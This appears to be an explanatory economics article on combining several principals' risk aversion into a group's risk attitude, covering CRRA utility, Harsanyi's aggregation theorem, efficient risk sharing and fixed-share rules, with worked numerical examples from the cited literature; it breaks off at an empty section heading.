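# Combining the risk aversion of several principals in group and AI decisions

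## Risk aversion, risk tolerance and the group's decision problem

People who share the outcome of a gamble often differ in how much risk they would accept on their own. Spouses may own an investment portfolio together and disagree about how much of it to put in shares. A pension fund invests a single pool of money for savers with different attitudes to risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) open *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* with three oil companies that could buy a drilling lease together, and ask whether the companies need to agree on how to split costs and revenues before they know if the lease is worth having. In each case, one decision determines the risk that everyone bears. Economists who study such decisions start from each member's risk attitude and work out what the group's attitude should be. A principal is any person or organisation on whose behalf someone decides,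 so the members of the group are the decision's principals.

### One person and one gamble

A coin toss that pays 50 on heads and 10 on tails has an average payoff of 30, yet many people would rather have a sure 25. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble, and the risk premium is the average payoff minus that amount. A risk-averse person has a positive risk premium.

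The standard explanation of risk aversion dates from 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli tried to solve a puzzle about a game in which the prize doubles with each coin toss until the first head appears. The average prize is infinite, but nobody seems willing to pay more than a modest sum to play. Bernoulli proposed that each further unit of money adds less to a person's utility than the one before. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), who tell this history in *Risk and Choice*, report that a player with a wealth of 10 and a logarithmic utility function would pay at most 2.88 for the game. Expected utility theory generalises Bernoulli's idea. Under the theory, a person weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. These require, among other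 things, that a person can rank any two gambles, and that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not reverse the ranking. Laboratory subjects often violate the theory, and some theorists reject it even as an ideal, but it remains the most widely used theory of risk, and nearly all the work on groups assumes it.

Under expected utility, risk aversion is a matter of how sharply the utility function u bends. Pratt (1964) made this precise in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same index independently. Suppose a person with wealth w faces a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ². The premium π that the person would pay to be rid of it satisfies u(w − π) = E[u(w + gamble)]. Approximating both sides near w gives

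u(w) − π u'(w) ≈ u(w) + ½σ² u''(w), and so π ≈ ½σ² × [−u''(w)/u'(w)].

The term in square brackets is absolute risk aversion. Its reciprocal, −u'(w)/u''(w), is absolute risk tolerance, which is measured in units of money. For gambles that risk a given proportion of wealth, the natural measure is relative risk aversion, γ = −x u''(x)/u'(x), which has no units.

The approximation holds only for small risks, but two people's risk aversion can also be compared for risks of any size. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a sure amount to a gamble, the second does too. Pratt proved that this is true exactly when the first person's utility function is an increasing convex transformation of the second's, meaning that it bends less throughout. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) restate the theorem in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*.

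### Constant relative risk aversion

The most common utility functions in applied work have the same γ at every level of x. These are the functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ = 1.

Someone with such a function treats proportional gambles alike whether rich or poor. If the coin toss paid 500 or 100 instead of 50 or 10, the certainty equivalent would be ten times as large. The toss between 50 and 10 and the first two certainty equivalents come from *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008), and the same calculation gives the third.

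| Relative risk aversion γ | Utility function | Certainty equivalent of 50 or 10 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log x | 22.36 | 7.64 |
| 2 | −1/x | 16.67 | 13.33 |
| 4 | −1/(3x³) | 12.57 | 17.43 |

A person with γ = 4 values the toss at little more than its worse outcome. Even if heads paid a billion, the certainty equivalent would stay below 12.60. This happens because all CRRA functions with γ above 1 have an upper bound, but fall without limit as x approaches zero. With γ = 2, as Wakker points out, a sure 2 beats an even chance of 1 or any other sum, however large. If very small payoffs are possible, the attitude of a member with such a function depends almost wholly on them.

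Estimates of γ also depend on what x includes. For example, a person might value an even chance of 400 or 200 the same as a sure 299. If x counts only the winnings, this person's γ is 0.06 by Wakker's figures, which is close to indifference to risk. If x also includes existing wealth of 100,000, the same valuation implies a γ of about 20. An estimate of γ is therefore of little use without knowing which definition of x its author used.

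Relative risk tolerance, τ = 1/γ, is often easier to work with for groups. Members with γ of 1, 2 and 4 have tolerances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A CRRA member who receives x has an absolute risk tolerance of τx, which is proportional to x.

Investment gives tolerance a concrete meaning. Suppose an investor puts a share α of wealth into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Let μ be the mean excess return, the amount by which the risky asset beats the safe one on average, and σ² its variance. The risky holding adds αμ to expected growth and costs a risk premium of roughly ½γα²σ², both as proportions of wealth. The difference is greatest at

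α ≈ μ/(γσ²) = τμ/σ².

Robert Merton derived the standard version of this formula in 1969, and Aliyev (2026) uses it as the benchmark for a single person in *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption*. The risky share does not depend on wealth and is proportional to risk tolerance. With an excess return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, μ/σ² equals 1, and investors with γ of 1, 2 and 4 hold 100, 50 and 25 per cent of their wealth in the risky asset. Aliyev's simulations assume an excess return of 10 per cent, at which the investor with γ = 4 would hold 62.5 per cent.

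### Adding the utilities of different people

A utility function describes a person's choices, but its numbers have no natural unit or zero. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show why in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* by building a utility scale from chances. In the coin toss, if 10 has a utility of 0 and 50 has a utility of 1, the utility of any sum in between is the chance of winning 50, and otherwise 10, that the person finds exactly as good as having the sum for certain. For the person with logarithmic utility, 22.36 has a utility of one half. Different endpoints would change the numbers according to u_new = a·u_old + b, with a positive, but the person's choices would stay the same.

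The choice of a and b does not matter when only one person is involved. When someone adds the utilities of several people, b still drops out of every comparison but a does not, because multiplying one member's utility by a thousand gives that member's wishes a thousand times as much weight in the total. The usual CRRA formula contains a hidden choice of a. Its marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of money, is x^(−γ). At x = 10 this is 0.1 for a member with γ = 1 and 0.0001 for a member with γ = 4, so in a plain sum an extra unit counts a thousand times more when it goes to the first member. If the same money is counted in tens, both members have x = 1 and a marginal utility of 1, so an extra unit counts equally for both, although nothing about the two people has changed. Anyone who adds utilities must choose a scale for each person, and this choice is called the normalisation.

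The main argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It assumes that every member and the group itself follow expected utility theory. It also assumes that the group respects unanimity, meaning that if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if someone strictly prefers it. It follows that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

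Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with two people, Ann and Bob, and the core of their argument needs only a coin. Suppose each can end up with a good outcome or a bad one. In one gamble, heads gives both of them the good outcome and tails gives both the bad one. In the other, the coin decides which of the two gets the good outcome while the other person gets the bad one. Ann has an even chance either way, and so has Bob. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent. Let U be the group's utility, and set it at zero when both fare badly. Expected utility then requires

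½U(both fare well) = ½U(only Ann does) + ½U(only Bob does),

and the group's utility from both faring well is the sum of its utilities from each faring well alone. Each of these terms must in turn be the member's own utility times a constant, because with Bob's outcome fixed unanimity obliges the group to rank gambles as Ann ranks them.

The most disputable step is the group's indifference between the two gambles. One treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands, and the other is certain to favour one of them. Someone who cares about that difference can accept unanimity for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several critics of Harsanyi have taken this position. The additive form is fairly robust to changes in the other assumptions. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon obtain a generalised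 version for people who cannot rank every pair of gambles. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) derive weighted sums from a unanimity principle that still applies when some members reserve judgment.

The multipliers in the sum are the Pareto weights, written λ. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine them. They also depend on how each member's utility is normalised, because doubling a member's utility scale and halving that member's weight leaves the group's choices unchanged. Giving members equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales.

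### What the group has to choose

In the general problem, the group chooses a gamble over a total payoff X and a sharing rule, which sets what each member receives for every possible value of X. The members agree on the probabilities. If they didn't, they would have reason to bet against one another, and disagreement about the facts would be hard to separate from differences in taste for risk. Each member also cares only about their own payoff, a restrictive assumption that *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* relaxes by letting members have preferences about how equitable the division is.

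If s_i(X) is the amount that member i receives, the group's utility from the total is

V(X) = λ₁u₁(s₁(X)) + … + λₙuₙ(sₙ(X)).

The group's freedom to choose a sharing rule depends on the kind of payoff. If the payoff is money that the members can divide as they like, they can share it efficiently, meaning that no other plan of division would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. Pratt and Zeckhauser state that efficient sharing requires the weighted marginal utility λ_i u_i'(x_i) to be the same for all members at every total. If it were higher for one member, moving a little money to that member would raise the weighted sum of utilities. If two members have equal weights, one with γ = 1 and the other with γ = 2, the condition is 1/x₁ = 1/x₂². The first member then receives 4 and the second 2 of a total of 6, and they receive 16 and 4 of a total of 20. The more risk-tolerant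 member takes most of the upside and most of the risk, and the members' percentage shares change with the total.

*Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty* (Chen, Laudagé and Zhu, 2026) models pooled investment with this kind of division. The manager in the model values each total at the highest weighted sum of the investors' utilities that any division of it can achieve. One natural choice is to set each investor's weight equal to their share of the capital, but Chen, Laudagé and Zhu note that even then the payouts will not in general be proportional to the contributions.

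Many groups cannot redivide the payoff so finely, because a contract or statute has fixed the shares in advance. If the two members have to split everything equally, they get 3 each from a total of 6 and 10 each from a total of 20. Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that requiring members to share in constant proportions typically reduces the group's efficiency, since the cautious member then bears risk that the bolder one would mind less.

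Other outcomes, such as a couple's home or a town's flood defences, serve everyone at once, so s_i(X) = X for every member. Aliyev models household consumption this way, with both spouses enjoying all of it, and contrasts it with private consumption, which they must divide. A common outcome and an equal split lead to the same formulas if x stands for what each member experiences or receives.

The outcome for a group is a list of payoffs, one for each member, and Hayashi (2020) points out in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* that the degree of risk aversion over such lists depends on which dimension one looks at. Fixing the sharing rule removes this ambiguity, because the group then has a utility function V over a single quantity, the total X. The group's absolute risk tolerance is −V'(X)/V''(X), which under efficient sharing equals the sum of the members' absolute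 tolerances. Its relative risk tolerance is that figure divided by X.

Monotonicity is the intuitive requirement that a group's risk tolerance never falls when a member's risk tolerance rises. Hayashi states a closely related axiom, that a society should become more risk-averse when its individuals do. Aliyev shows for couples that a weighted sum of utilities can violate monotonicity even when the weights stay constant. But constant weights are hard to define here. When a member's γ changes, the utility function changes shape, and no neutral rule determines which multiple of the new function is on the same scale as the old one.

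## Group risk tolerance when the payoff is divided efficiently

The rule that members' absolute tolerances add up under efficient sharing grew out of the economics of insurance. Insurance companies pass some of their risks to one another through reinsurance, and Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, asked whether an ordinary market could distribute those risks well. He found that a price exists at which supply equals demand, but that companies that each take this price as given will not in general divide the risks efficiently. They have to negotiate, so he proposed treating the problem as a cooperative game. The condition for efficiency, equal weighted marginal utilities, is now often named after Borch, although it appeared in earlier work by Arrow.

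Robert Wilson turned from how risks are divided to how they are chosen in *The Theory of Syndicates* (*Econometrica*, 1968), which concerns groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. An earlier paper, *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had shown that, in one tractable case, a syndicate acts like an individual whose risk preferences and probability assessments combine those of its members according to explicit formulas.

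### Why the tolerances add up

The derivation considers each possible total separately. Any efficient plan of division maximises a sum of the members' expected utilities, weighted by some set of Pareto weights. Because the members agree on the probabilities, the probability of each outcome multiplies all their utilities alike, so the group can find the best division of a total without knowing how likely that total is. The cause of the total does not matter either. If a fire insurer and a storm insurer have pooled their business efficiently, each insurer's share of a total loss of 10 million is the same whether fires or storms caused it. Economists call this the mutuality principle, and *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) treats it as a main message of the theory.

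Let W be a possible total and x_i the amount of it that member i receives. The group's problem is to

maximise λ₁u₁(x₁) + … + λₙuₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ = W.

At the solution all members have the same weighted marginal utility. It equals V'(W), the value to the group of one more unit, since the group would gain equally whoever received that unit:

λ_i u_i'(x_i) = V'(W) for every member i.

The equality must still hold after a small change in W. Differentiating both sides gives

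λ_i u_i''(x_i) × x_i'(W) = V''(W),

where x_i'(W) is the part of an extra unit that goes to member i. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the weight λ_i and leaves only ratios of first to second derivatives, which are absolute risk tolerances. With T_i for the member's tolerance and T for the group's,

x_i'(W) = T_i(x_i) / T(W).

Each member takes a part of any marginal gain or loss in proportion to their absolute tolerance. The parts must add up to one, so

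T(W) = T₁(x₁) + … + Tₙ(xₙ).

Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, credit both equations to Wilson and build their results on them. Actuaries use the same relation. Wyler (1990), in *Pareto Optimal Risk Exchanges and a System of Differential Equations*, characterises every efficient exchange between insurers with equations linking marginal shares to risk aversion.

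As a rule of thumb, a person's absolute tolerance is roughly the amount r at which they would be indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of winning r or losing r/2. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, takes this rule from the decision analyst Ronald Howard and notes that it is quite accurate for exponential utility, under which absolute tolerance is the same at every payoff. Suppose three partners have exponential utility and tolerances of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Their combined tolerance is the sum, 60,000, so as a group they should be roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning 60,000 or losing 30,000. None of them would accept that gamble alone. But if they split it in the ratio 1:2:3, the first partner could win 10,000 or lose 5,000, the second could win 20,000 or lose 10,000, and the third could win 30,000 or lose 15,000,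 so each would be roughly indifferent to their own share.

The total risk premium depends on how the partners divide the venture. Pratt's approximation puts each partner's premium at the variance of their share divided by twice their absolute tolerance. For a venture with a standard deviation of 12,000, the premiums under the 1:2:3 split are 200, 400 and 600, or 1,200 in total. If the partners took a third each, the total would be 1,467, including 800 for the most cautious partner. If the boldest partner bore the whole risk, the premium would be 2,400. If the venture's average profit is 1,300, it is therefore worth having under the efficient split but not under the other two.

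All this assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. Agreement is plausible among reinsurers, who trade under a duty of utmost good faith, but members of other groups may see the odds differently. *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2003) examines groups that share risks efficiently even though their members have different expectations. The beliefs that represent such a group as a whole generally change with its wealth. The group's pessimism is an average of the members' pessimism weighted by their absolute risk tolerance, so the members who take most of the risk have the most influence on the group's beliefs. Wilson had tied the existence of syndicates with different beliefs to linear contracts, under which each member's payoff is a straight-line function of the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983)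 corrected this by showing that linear contracts are sufficient, but are necessary only if the syndicate has to exist whatever its members believe.

### The formula for constant relative risk aversion

Putting the CRRA members' absolute tolerances, τ_i x_i, into the sum and dividing by W gives the group's relative risk tolerance:

τ_group(W) = (x₁/W)τ₁ + … + (xₙ/W)τₙ.

The group's relative risk tolerance is the average of the members' relative tolerances, weighted by their shares of the total. Its relative risk aversion, γ, is the reciprocal of that average, which is a weighted harmonic mean of the members' γ. A harmonic mean lies closer to the low values than an ordinary average does. If two members with γ of 1 and 4 each receive half of the total, the group's γ is 1.6, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

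Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986), in *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, arrived at the same mean from market behaviour. They looked for one expected-utility maximiser whose demand would match the combined demand of many people with fixed shares of income. If the people have different values of γ, no single maximiser matches their demand at every set of prices, but one whose γ is the income-weighted harmonic mean of theirs comes close. At prices where everyone avoids risk altogether, this maximiser exactly matches both their combined demand and its response to small price changes.

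If all members have the same γ, the average is 1/γ whatever the shares are. An efficient division equalizes weighted marginal utilities, so λ_i x_i^(−γ) is the same for everyone and each x_i is proportional to λ_i^(1/γ) at every W. Each member's share therefore stays constant as W changes, and V is a CRRA function with the common γ.

When the γs differ, an efficient division cannot give each member a constant percentage of the payoff. In the earlier example of two members with equal weights and γs of 1 and 2, efficiency requires x₁ = x₂². The table shows both the division and the group's risk tolerance.

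| Total W | Bolder member (γ = 1) receives | Cautious member (γ = 2) receives | Bolder member's part of an extra unit | Group relative tolerance | Group relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.667 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.833 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 89% | 0.9 | 1.11 |

When the total is 20, for example, the bolder member gets 80 per cent and the cautious member 20 per cent, so the group's tolerance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

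The bolder member in effect sells insurance to the cautious one, who pays for it in good outcomes and collects in bad ones. Compared with an equal split, the bolder member receives 0.125 less when the total is 0.75 and 6 more when it is 20. At every total, a 1 per cent change in W changes member i's payoff by τ_i/τ_group per cent. When the total is 2, that is 1.33 per cent for the bolder member and 0.67 per cent for the cautious one.

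The protection is limited in money terms, however. When the total falls to 0.11, the bolder member has 0.01 and the cautious member has 0.1. The bolder member then bears only a sixth of any further loss, because they have almost nothing left to lose. The group's tolerance is now 0.55, which makes it nearly as cautious as its more cautious member.

Efficient sharing gives the group a utility function, but its members can still disagree about a choice. Once the division of every possible total is known, the group can value a large gamble. An even chance of 20 or 0.75 has a certainty equivalent of 2.69 for the group, compared with 3.87 for someone with γ = 1 who owned the whole gamble and 1.45 for someone with γ = 2. The group is therefore indifferent between the gamble and a sure 2.69, but neither member is. The sure total would give the bolder member 1.48 and the cautious member 1.22. The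 bolder member's part of the gamble, 16 or 0.25, is as good to that member as a sure 2, so that member would rather gamble. The cautious member's part, 4 or 0.5, is worth only a sure 0.89, so that member would rather take the sure total. The group is indifferent because the bolder member's gain from gambling balances the cautious member's loss in the weighted sum of their utilities.

### How tolerance changes with the group's wealth

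The rise in tolerance down the table is a general result. As the total grows, members with above-average tolerance receive more than their present share of each extra unit, so their weight in the average increases. Differentiating the share-weighted formula gives the speed of the change:

dτ_group/dW = Var(τ) / (τ_group × W),

where Var(τ) is the variance of the members' relative tolerances, again weighted by their shares. The variance is positive whenever the tolerances differ, so the group's relative risk aversion falls as it gets richer even though no member's does. At a total of 2 the variance is 0.0625, and tolerance rises by about 0.042 for each extra unit.

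Hara and colleagues prove a corresponding result for absolute tolerance. For CRRA members, T''(W) equals the weighted variance of the τs, divided by T(W). The weights this time are the members' parts of an extra unit. The graph of the group's absolute tolerance against its total therefore bends upwards, although each member's graph is a straight line. More generally, if every member's absolute tolerance is convex, so is the group's. Differences between members can even make the group's function convex when the members' functions are concave.

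The group's relative tolerance moves between the most cautious member's τ, when the total is close to zero, and the least cautious member's τ, when the total is very large, because those members receive nearly all of the total in each case. Hara and colleagues, following Wilson, use "cautiousness" differently, to mean the slope of absolute tolerance. For a CRRA member this slope is τ, so their most "cautious" member is the least risk-averse.

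As the total grows, the share of a member between the extremes of risk aversion can rise and then fall. Suppose three members have γ of 1, 2 and 4 and equal weights. The middle member receives 9 per cent of a total of 0.11, a third of a total of 3 and 10 per cent of a total of 93. Hara and colleagues show that such a member's payoff always rises at an increasing rate at first and then at a decreasing rate. The change comes where the slope of the group's absolute tolerance equals the member's own τ, here at a total of about 0.81. This pattern does not appear in models with two members, because each member is at one of the extremes.

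An economist who replaces a varied population with one typical CRRA person can therefore undervalue some assets. If the economist draws a straight line that touches the curve of the group's absolute risk tolerance at one level of wealth, and uses it at all levels, the line understates the group's tolerance everywhere else. Hara and colleagues prove that this undervalues any asset whose payoff rises with total wealth. They also cite a survey in which the median γ was around 7, with 5 per cent of respondents at 33 or more and 5 per cent at 1.3 or less. A population like that could in principle have almost any attitude to risk, depending on its wealth.

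The group's tolerance changes little for gambles of moderate size. In the example with two members, it stays between about 0.73 and 0.77 when a total of 2 rises or falls by 20 per cent. A constant γ equal to the harmonic mean is therefore a good approximation for such gambles. It is a poor approximation for gambles that could multiply the total or wipe out most of it, and over long periods in which gains or losses accumulate.

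Chen and Lambrecht (2019), in *Financial Policies and Internal Governance with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, study that long-run case. Several CRRA investors own a firm and agree on a single investment policy, but can tailor the payouts to each of them. At every moment, the firm's best risky share is a weighted average of the shares the investors would choose alone. The weights shift towards the bolder investors as the firm prospers and towards the cautious ones as it loses money, so the firm takes more risk and borrows more after gains, and does less of both after losses.

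Suppose that two investors with relative risk aversion (γ) of 1 and 2 each invest 100 in separate accounts, and that the ratio of the mean excess return to its variance is 1, so that they hold 100 and 50 per cent of their wealth in shares. Together they hold 150 out of 200 in shares, or 75 per cent. If shares rise by 40 per cent and cash earns nothing, the accounts grow to 140 and 120. After each investor rebalances to their original mix, the combined holding is 200 out of 260, or 77 per cent. If shares fall by 40 per cent instead, the accounts shrink to 60 and 80, and the combined holding after rebalancing is 71 per cent. A pool that reproduces what the investors would have achieved separately must change its proportion in shares in the same way, even though neither investor's attitude to risk has changed.

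Chen and Lambrecht compare the least risk-averse investor's claim on the firm to common stock, with most of the upside and heavy exposure to losses. The other investors hold something like preferred stock, since their payouts rise more and more slowly as the firm grows, although with CRRA utility they never stop rising. Proportional shares cannot produce such claims. Smith therefore distinguishes Wilson's syndicates, whose members write contracts for each possible outcome, from ordinary shareholders, whose percentage shares are the same whatever the outcome. In *Resolving Tensions Between Heterogeneous Investors in a Startup*, Chen and Lambrecht (2025) apply the approach to startups with undiversified investors. The best investment policy again takes more risk in good times.

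### How Pareto weights change the group's tolerance

The weights λ dropped out of the derivation, but they still affect the result because they determine the shares. For CRRA members the amounts are

x_i = (λ_i / V'(W))^(τ_i).

In the example with γ of 1 and 2, equal weights split a total of 2 evenly, and the group's tolerance is 0.75. If the bolder member has four times the other's weight, the bolder member gets 1.41 and the cautious one 0.59, and the group's tolerance rises to 0.85. If the cautious member has four times the weight, the bolder member gets 0.54 and the cautious one 1.46, and the group's tolerance falls to 0.63. At a given total, the group's tolerance lies between the two members' tolerances. The weights determine where, and extreme enough weights can bring it as close as one likes to either member's. The shares also depend on the tolerances, so a rise in one member's τ need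 not raise the average.

Choosing the weights amounts to choosing how to divide one reference total. Once the members agree on that division, the equation for marginal shares determines how they must divide every other total. A division is often easier to judge than a set of weights, because the weights also depend on the scale of each utility function.

The choice of scale can greatly change the results in the collective-investment model that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. They simulate a pool with a capital of 2.5 and four investors. In one case, three cautious investors have γ = 4.5, a bold one has γ = 1.5, and all have equal weights. If they divide a sure total of 2.5 efficiently under the usual CRRA formula, the bold investor receives 0.36 and each cautious investor 0.71, and the group's relative tolerance is 0.29. If the same money is counted in units a tenth as large,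 the total becomes 25. With the same formula and weights, the bold investor then receives 69 per cent of the total instead of 14 per cent, and the group's relative tolerance rises to 0.53.

Even when investors are equally risk-averse, weights that look natural can redistribute a lot of value. One setting in the same simulations has four investors with γ = 3 and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which Chen and colleagues interpret as shares of the capital. Payoffs are proportional to the cube roots of the weights, so a weight seven times as large gives a payoff only 1.91 times as large. The investor who supplied 70 per cent of the capital gets about 39 per cent of the pool's value, while the others, who supplied 10 per cent each, get about 20 per cent each.

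The pool has to meet a rule about its probability of reaching certain levels of wealth. Chen and colleagues report, as one of the model's main findings, that small contributors can bear a disproportionate part of the resulting loss. In the case just described, however, the rule reduces everyone's certainty equivalent by the same 17.4 per cent, so the large investor, who has 39 per cent of the payoff, bears 39 per cent of the total loss. The gap between 39 and 70 per cent comes from the choice of weights and would exist without any regulation.

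Chen and Lambrecht derive the weights that avoid such transfers by requiring that joining the pool leave each investor exactly as well off as investing alone. If all investors have the same γ, each weight must then be proportional to the investor's capital raised to the power γ. For example, if γ = 3, an investor who contributes 70 per cent of the capital must have 343 times the weight of one who contributes 10 per cent, not 7 times. Weights proportional to capital are correct only when everyone has logarithmic utility. When the γs differ, the correct weights also depend on market returns and on how the investors discount the future.

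Insurance theory has a similar criterion, financial fairness, which requires that what each participant gives up has the same market value as what they receive. *Linear versus Nonlinear Allocation Rules in Risk Sharing under Financial Fairness* cites a 1979 proof by Bühlmann and Jewell that, under mild assumptions, exactly one efficient division meets this condition. Contributions and prices then determine the weights, and the unit of account does not affect the outcome. In Chen and Lambrecht's model, the group's relative tolerance at the start is the average of the members' τ, weighted by the capital they put in. If an investor with γ = 1.5 supplies 70 per cent of the money and three with γ = 4.5 supply 10 per cent each, the group starts with a tolerance of 0.53, or a relative risk aversion of about 1.9.

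## Group risk tolerance under equal and fixed shares

Few groups write the detailed contracts that efficient division needs. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of people who jointly own a portfolio of stocks. For the division to be efficient, an owner's share of the gain on one stock may have to depend on the gains on all the other stocks, and the owner's share of the tenth dollar may have to differ from their share of the first. A group that cannot tailor the division in this way still has a utility function over its total payoff, but its risk tolerance follows a different formula.

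### Equal shares and common outcomes

Suppose every member receives the same amount c, either as an equal part of a total or as a common outcome. The group's utility is

V(c) = λ₁u₁(c) + … + λₙuₙ(c).

A CRRA member's marginal utility is c^(−γ_i), and its derivative is −γ_i c^(−γ_i−1). Writing Σ for a sum over all members,

V'(c) = Σ λ_i c^(−γ_i) and V''(c) = −(1/c) Σ γ_i λ_i c^(−γ_i).

The group's relative risk aversion is −cV''(c)/V'(c), so

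γ_group(c) = Σ γ_i λ_i c^(−γ_i) / Σ λ_i c^(−γ_i).

This is the weighted arithmetic mean of the members' γ, with weights λ_i c^(−γ_i). Each weight is the member's Pareto weight multiplied by their marginal utility at c, so it changes with c even when λ_i does not.

In this example, one member has γ = 1, the other has γ = 4, and their Pareto weights are equal. In the table, a member's influence is their weight as a percentage of the two weights' sum.

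| Each member receives c | Marginal utility, γ = 1 | Marginal utility, γ = 4 | Cautious member's influence | Group relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 89% | 3.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 11% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

When c is small, the cautious member's marginal utility is very large, so a further loss to that member outweighs almost anything that happens to the other. When c is large, the cautious member's marginal utility is close to zero. That member is still just as averse to proportional risks, but this aversion now counts for very little in the group's sum of utilities. To keep half of the influence, the cautious member would need eight times the other's Pareto weight at c = 2 and a thousand times at c = 10.

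In one market, these two people would hold 100 and 25 per cent of their wealth in shares if each invested alone. As a couple who consume everything jointly, they would hold roughly 27 per cent in shares at c = 0.5, 40 per cent at c = 1 and 75 per cent at c = 2. If their wealth doubled, taking them from c = 1 to c = 2, they would nearly double the proportion they hold in shares, even though neither spouse's risk aversion had changed.

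The shift is faster when the members differ more. Differentiating the formula shows that a 1 per cent rise in c lowers γ_group by one hundredth of the influence-weighted variance of the members' γ. In the example, this variance is 2.25 at c = 1. If the same total is divided efficiently, with the same Pareto weights, the group's γ also falls as the total grows, but only about a quarter as fast.

Aliyev simulates this dependence on wealth for spouses with γ of 4 and 8. Rich households choose almost exactly the risky share that the bolder spouse would choose alone, and poor households choose almost exactly the cautious spouse's. This happens even when the spouse whose choice prevails has a Pareto weight of only 0.001 and the other has 0.999. In the formula, the ratio of the two marginal utilities is c⁴, so a bolder spouse with a weight of 0.001 has half the influence at c = 5.6 and 99 per cent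 of it by c = 20.

Aliyev concludes that researchers cannot infer spouses' bargaining power from a household's portfolio unless they also know the household's wealth. In the example with γ of 1 and 4, a group γ of 1.33 is consistent both with equal weights at c = 2 and with the less risk-averse member having eight times the other's weight at c = 1.

The level c = 1 has no special meaning, because the scale of CRRA utilities depends on the unit of money. Changing the unit while keeping the same λ would move the point at which influence shifts from one member to the other. With any constant set of λ, though, influence shifts to the less risk-averse member as the group gets richer. Changing one member's γ changes both that member's weight and the value that enters the average, so the group's risk aversion need not move in the same direction as that member's.

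### Fixed percentages

Suppose now that member i always receives a fixed fraction a_i of the total W. The group's utility is V(W) = Σ λ_i u_i(a_i W), and one more unit for the group brings the member only a_i. The marginal utility of the total is therefore Σ λ_i a_i (a_i W)^(−γ_i), and the same steps as before give

γ_group(W) = Σ γ_i λ_i a_i (a_i W)^(−γ_i) / Σ λ_i a_i (a_i W)^(−γ_i).

In *How Suboptimal are Linear Sharing Rules?*, Jensen and Nielsen (2016) derive this formula for two investors and interpret each weight as the investor's contribution to the group's marginal utility of wealth. Under equal division, every a_i is 1/n.

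A larger fraction a_i raises a member's weight because the member receives more of each extra unit, but it also lowers the weight because the member's higher payoff reduces their marginal utility. The two effects together make the weight proportional to a_i^(1−γ_i). If γ_i is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so a larger share of the payoff gives the member less influence on the decision.

In the example with γ of 1 and 4 and equal λ, an equal split of a total of 2 gives a group γ of 2.5. The group's γ rises to 3.67 if the bolder member receives three quarters of the total and falls to 1.69 if the cautious member does. Under efficient division, a larger share for the bolder member lowers the group's γ instead, because the group's tolerance is an average that gives more weight to members with larger shares. With fixed percentages, a cautious member who receives only 0.5 has a marginal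 utility of 16, so the pool's manager has to protect that member above all. Setting each λ_i equal to the member's percentage makes the weight proportional to a_i^(2−γ_i), so anyone with γ above 2 still gets more weight as their share shrinks.

Over long periods, the size of the total comes to matter more than the percentages. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, studies a fund whose manager maximises a weighted sum of the investors' CRRA utilities of final wealth. If every investor has a γ of at least 1 and interest rates are positive in the long run, the fund's best portfolio today approaches the one its least risk-averse investor would choose as the horizon lengthens. This is because compound growth makes large final totals likely, and at large totals that investor has nearly all the influence.

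The same convergence occurs under efficient sharing, but Yamamichi finds that it is usually slower. Suppose the two least risk-averse investors have γ of 4 and 5. Under fixed percentages, Yamamichi's bound on the remaining gap shrinks almost in proportion to today's price of one unit of money paid with certainty at the horizon. Under efficient sharing, it shrinks only with the fifth root of that price. At 2 per cent interest over 50 years, the price is 0.37 and its fifth root is 0.82. A pension fund for young savers that keeps its λ constant could therefore start with a portfolio that suits its least risk-averse member but almost none of the others.

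### Why freedom to divide makes a group bolder

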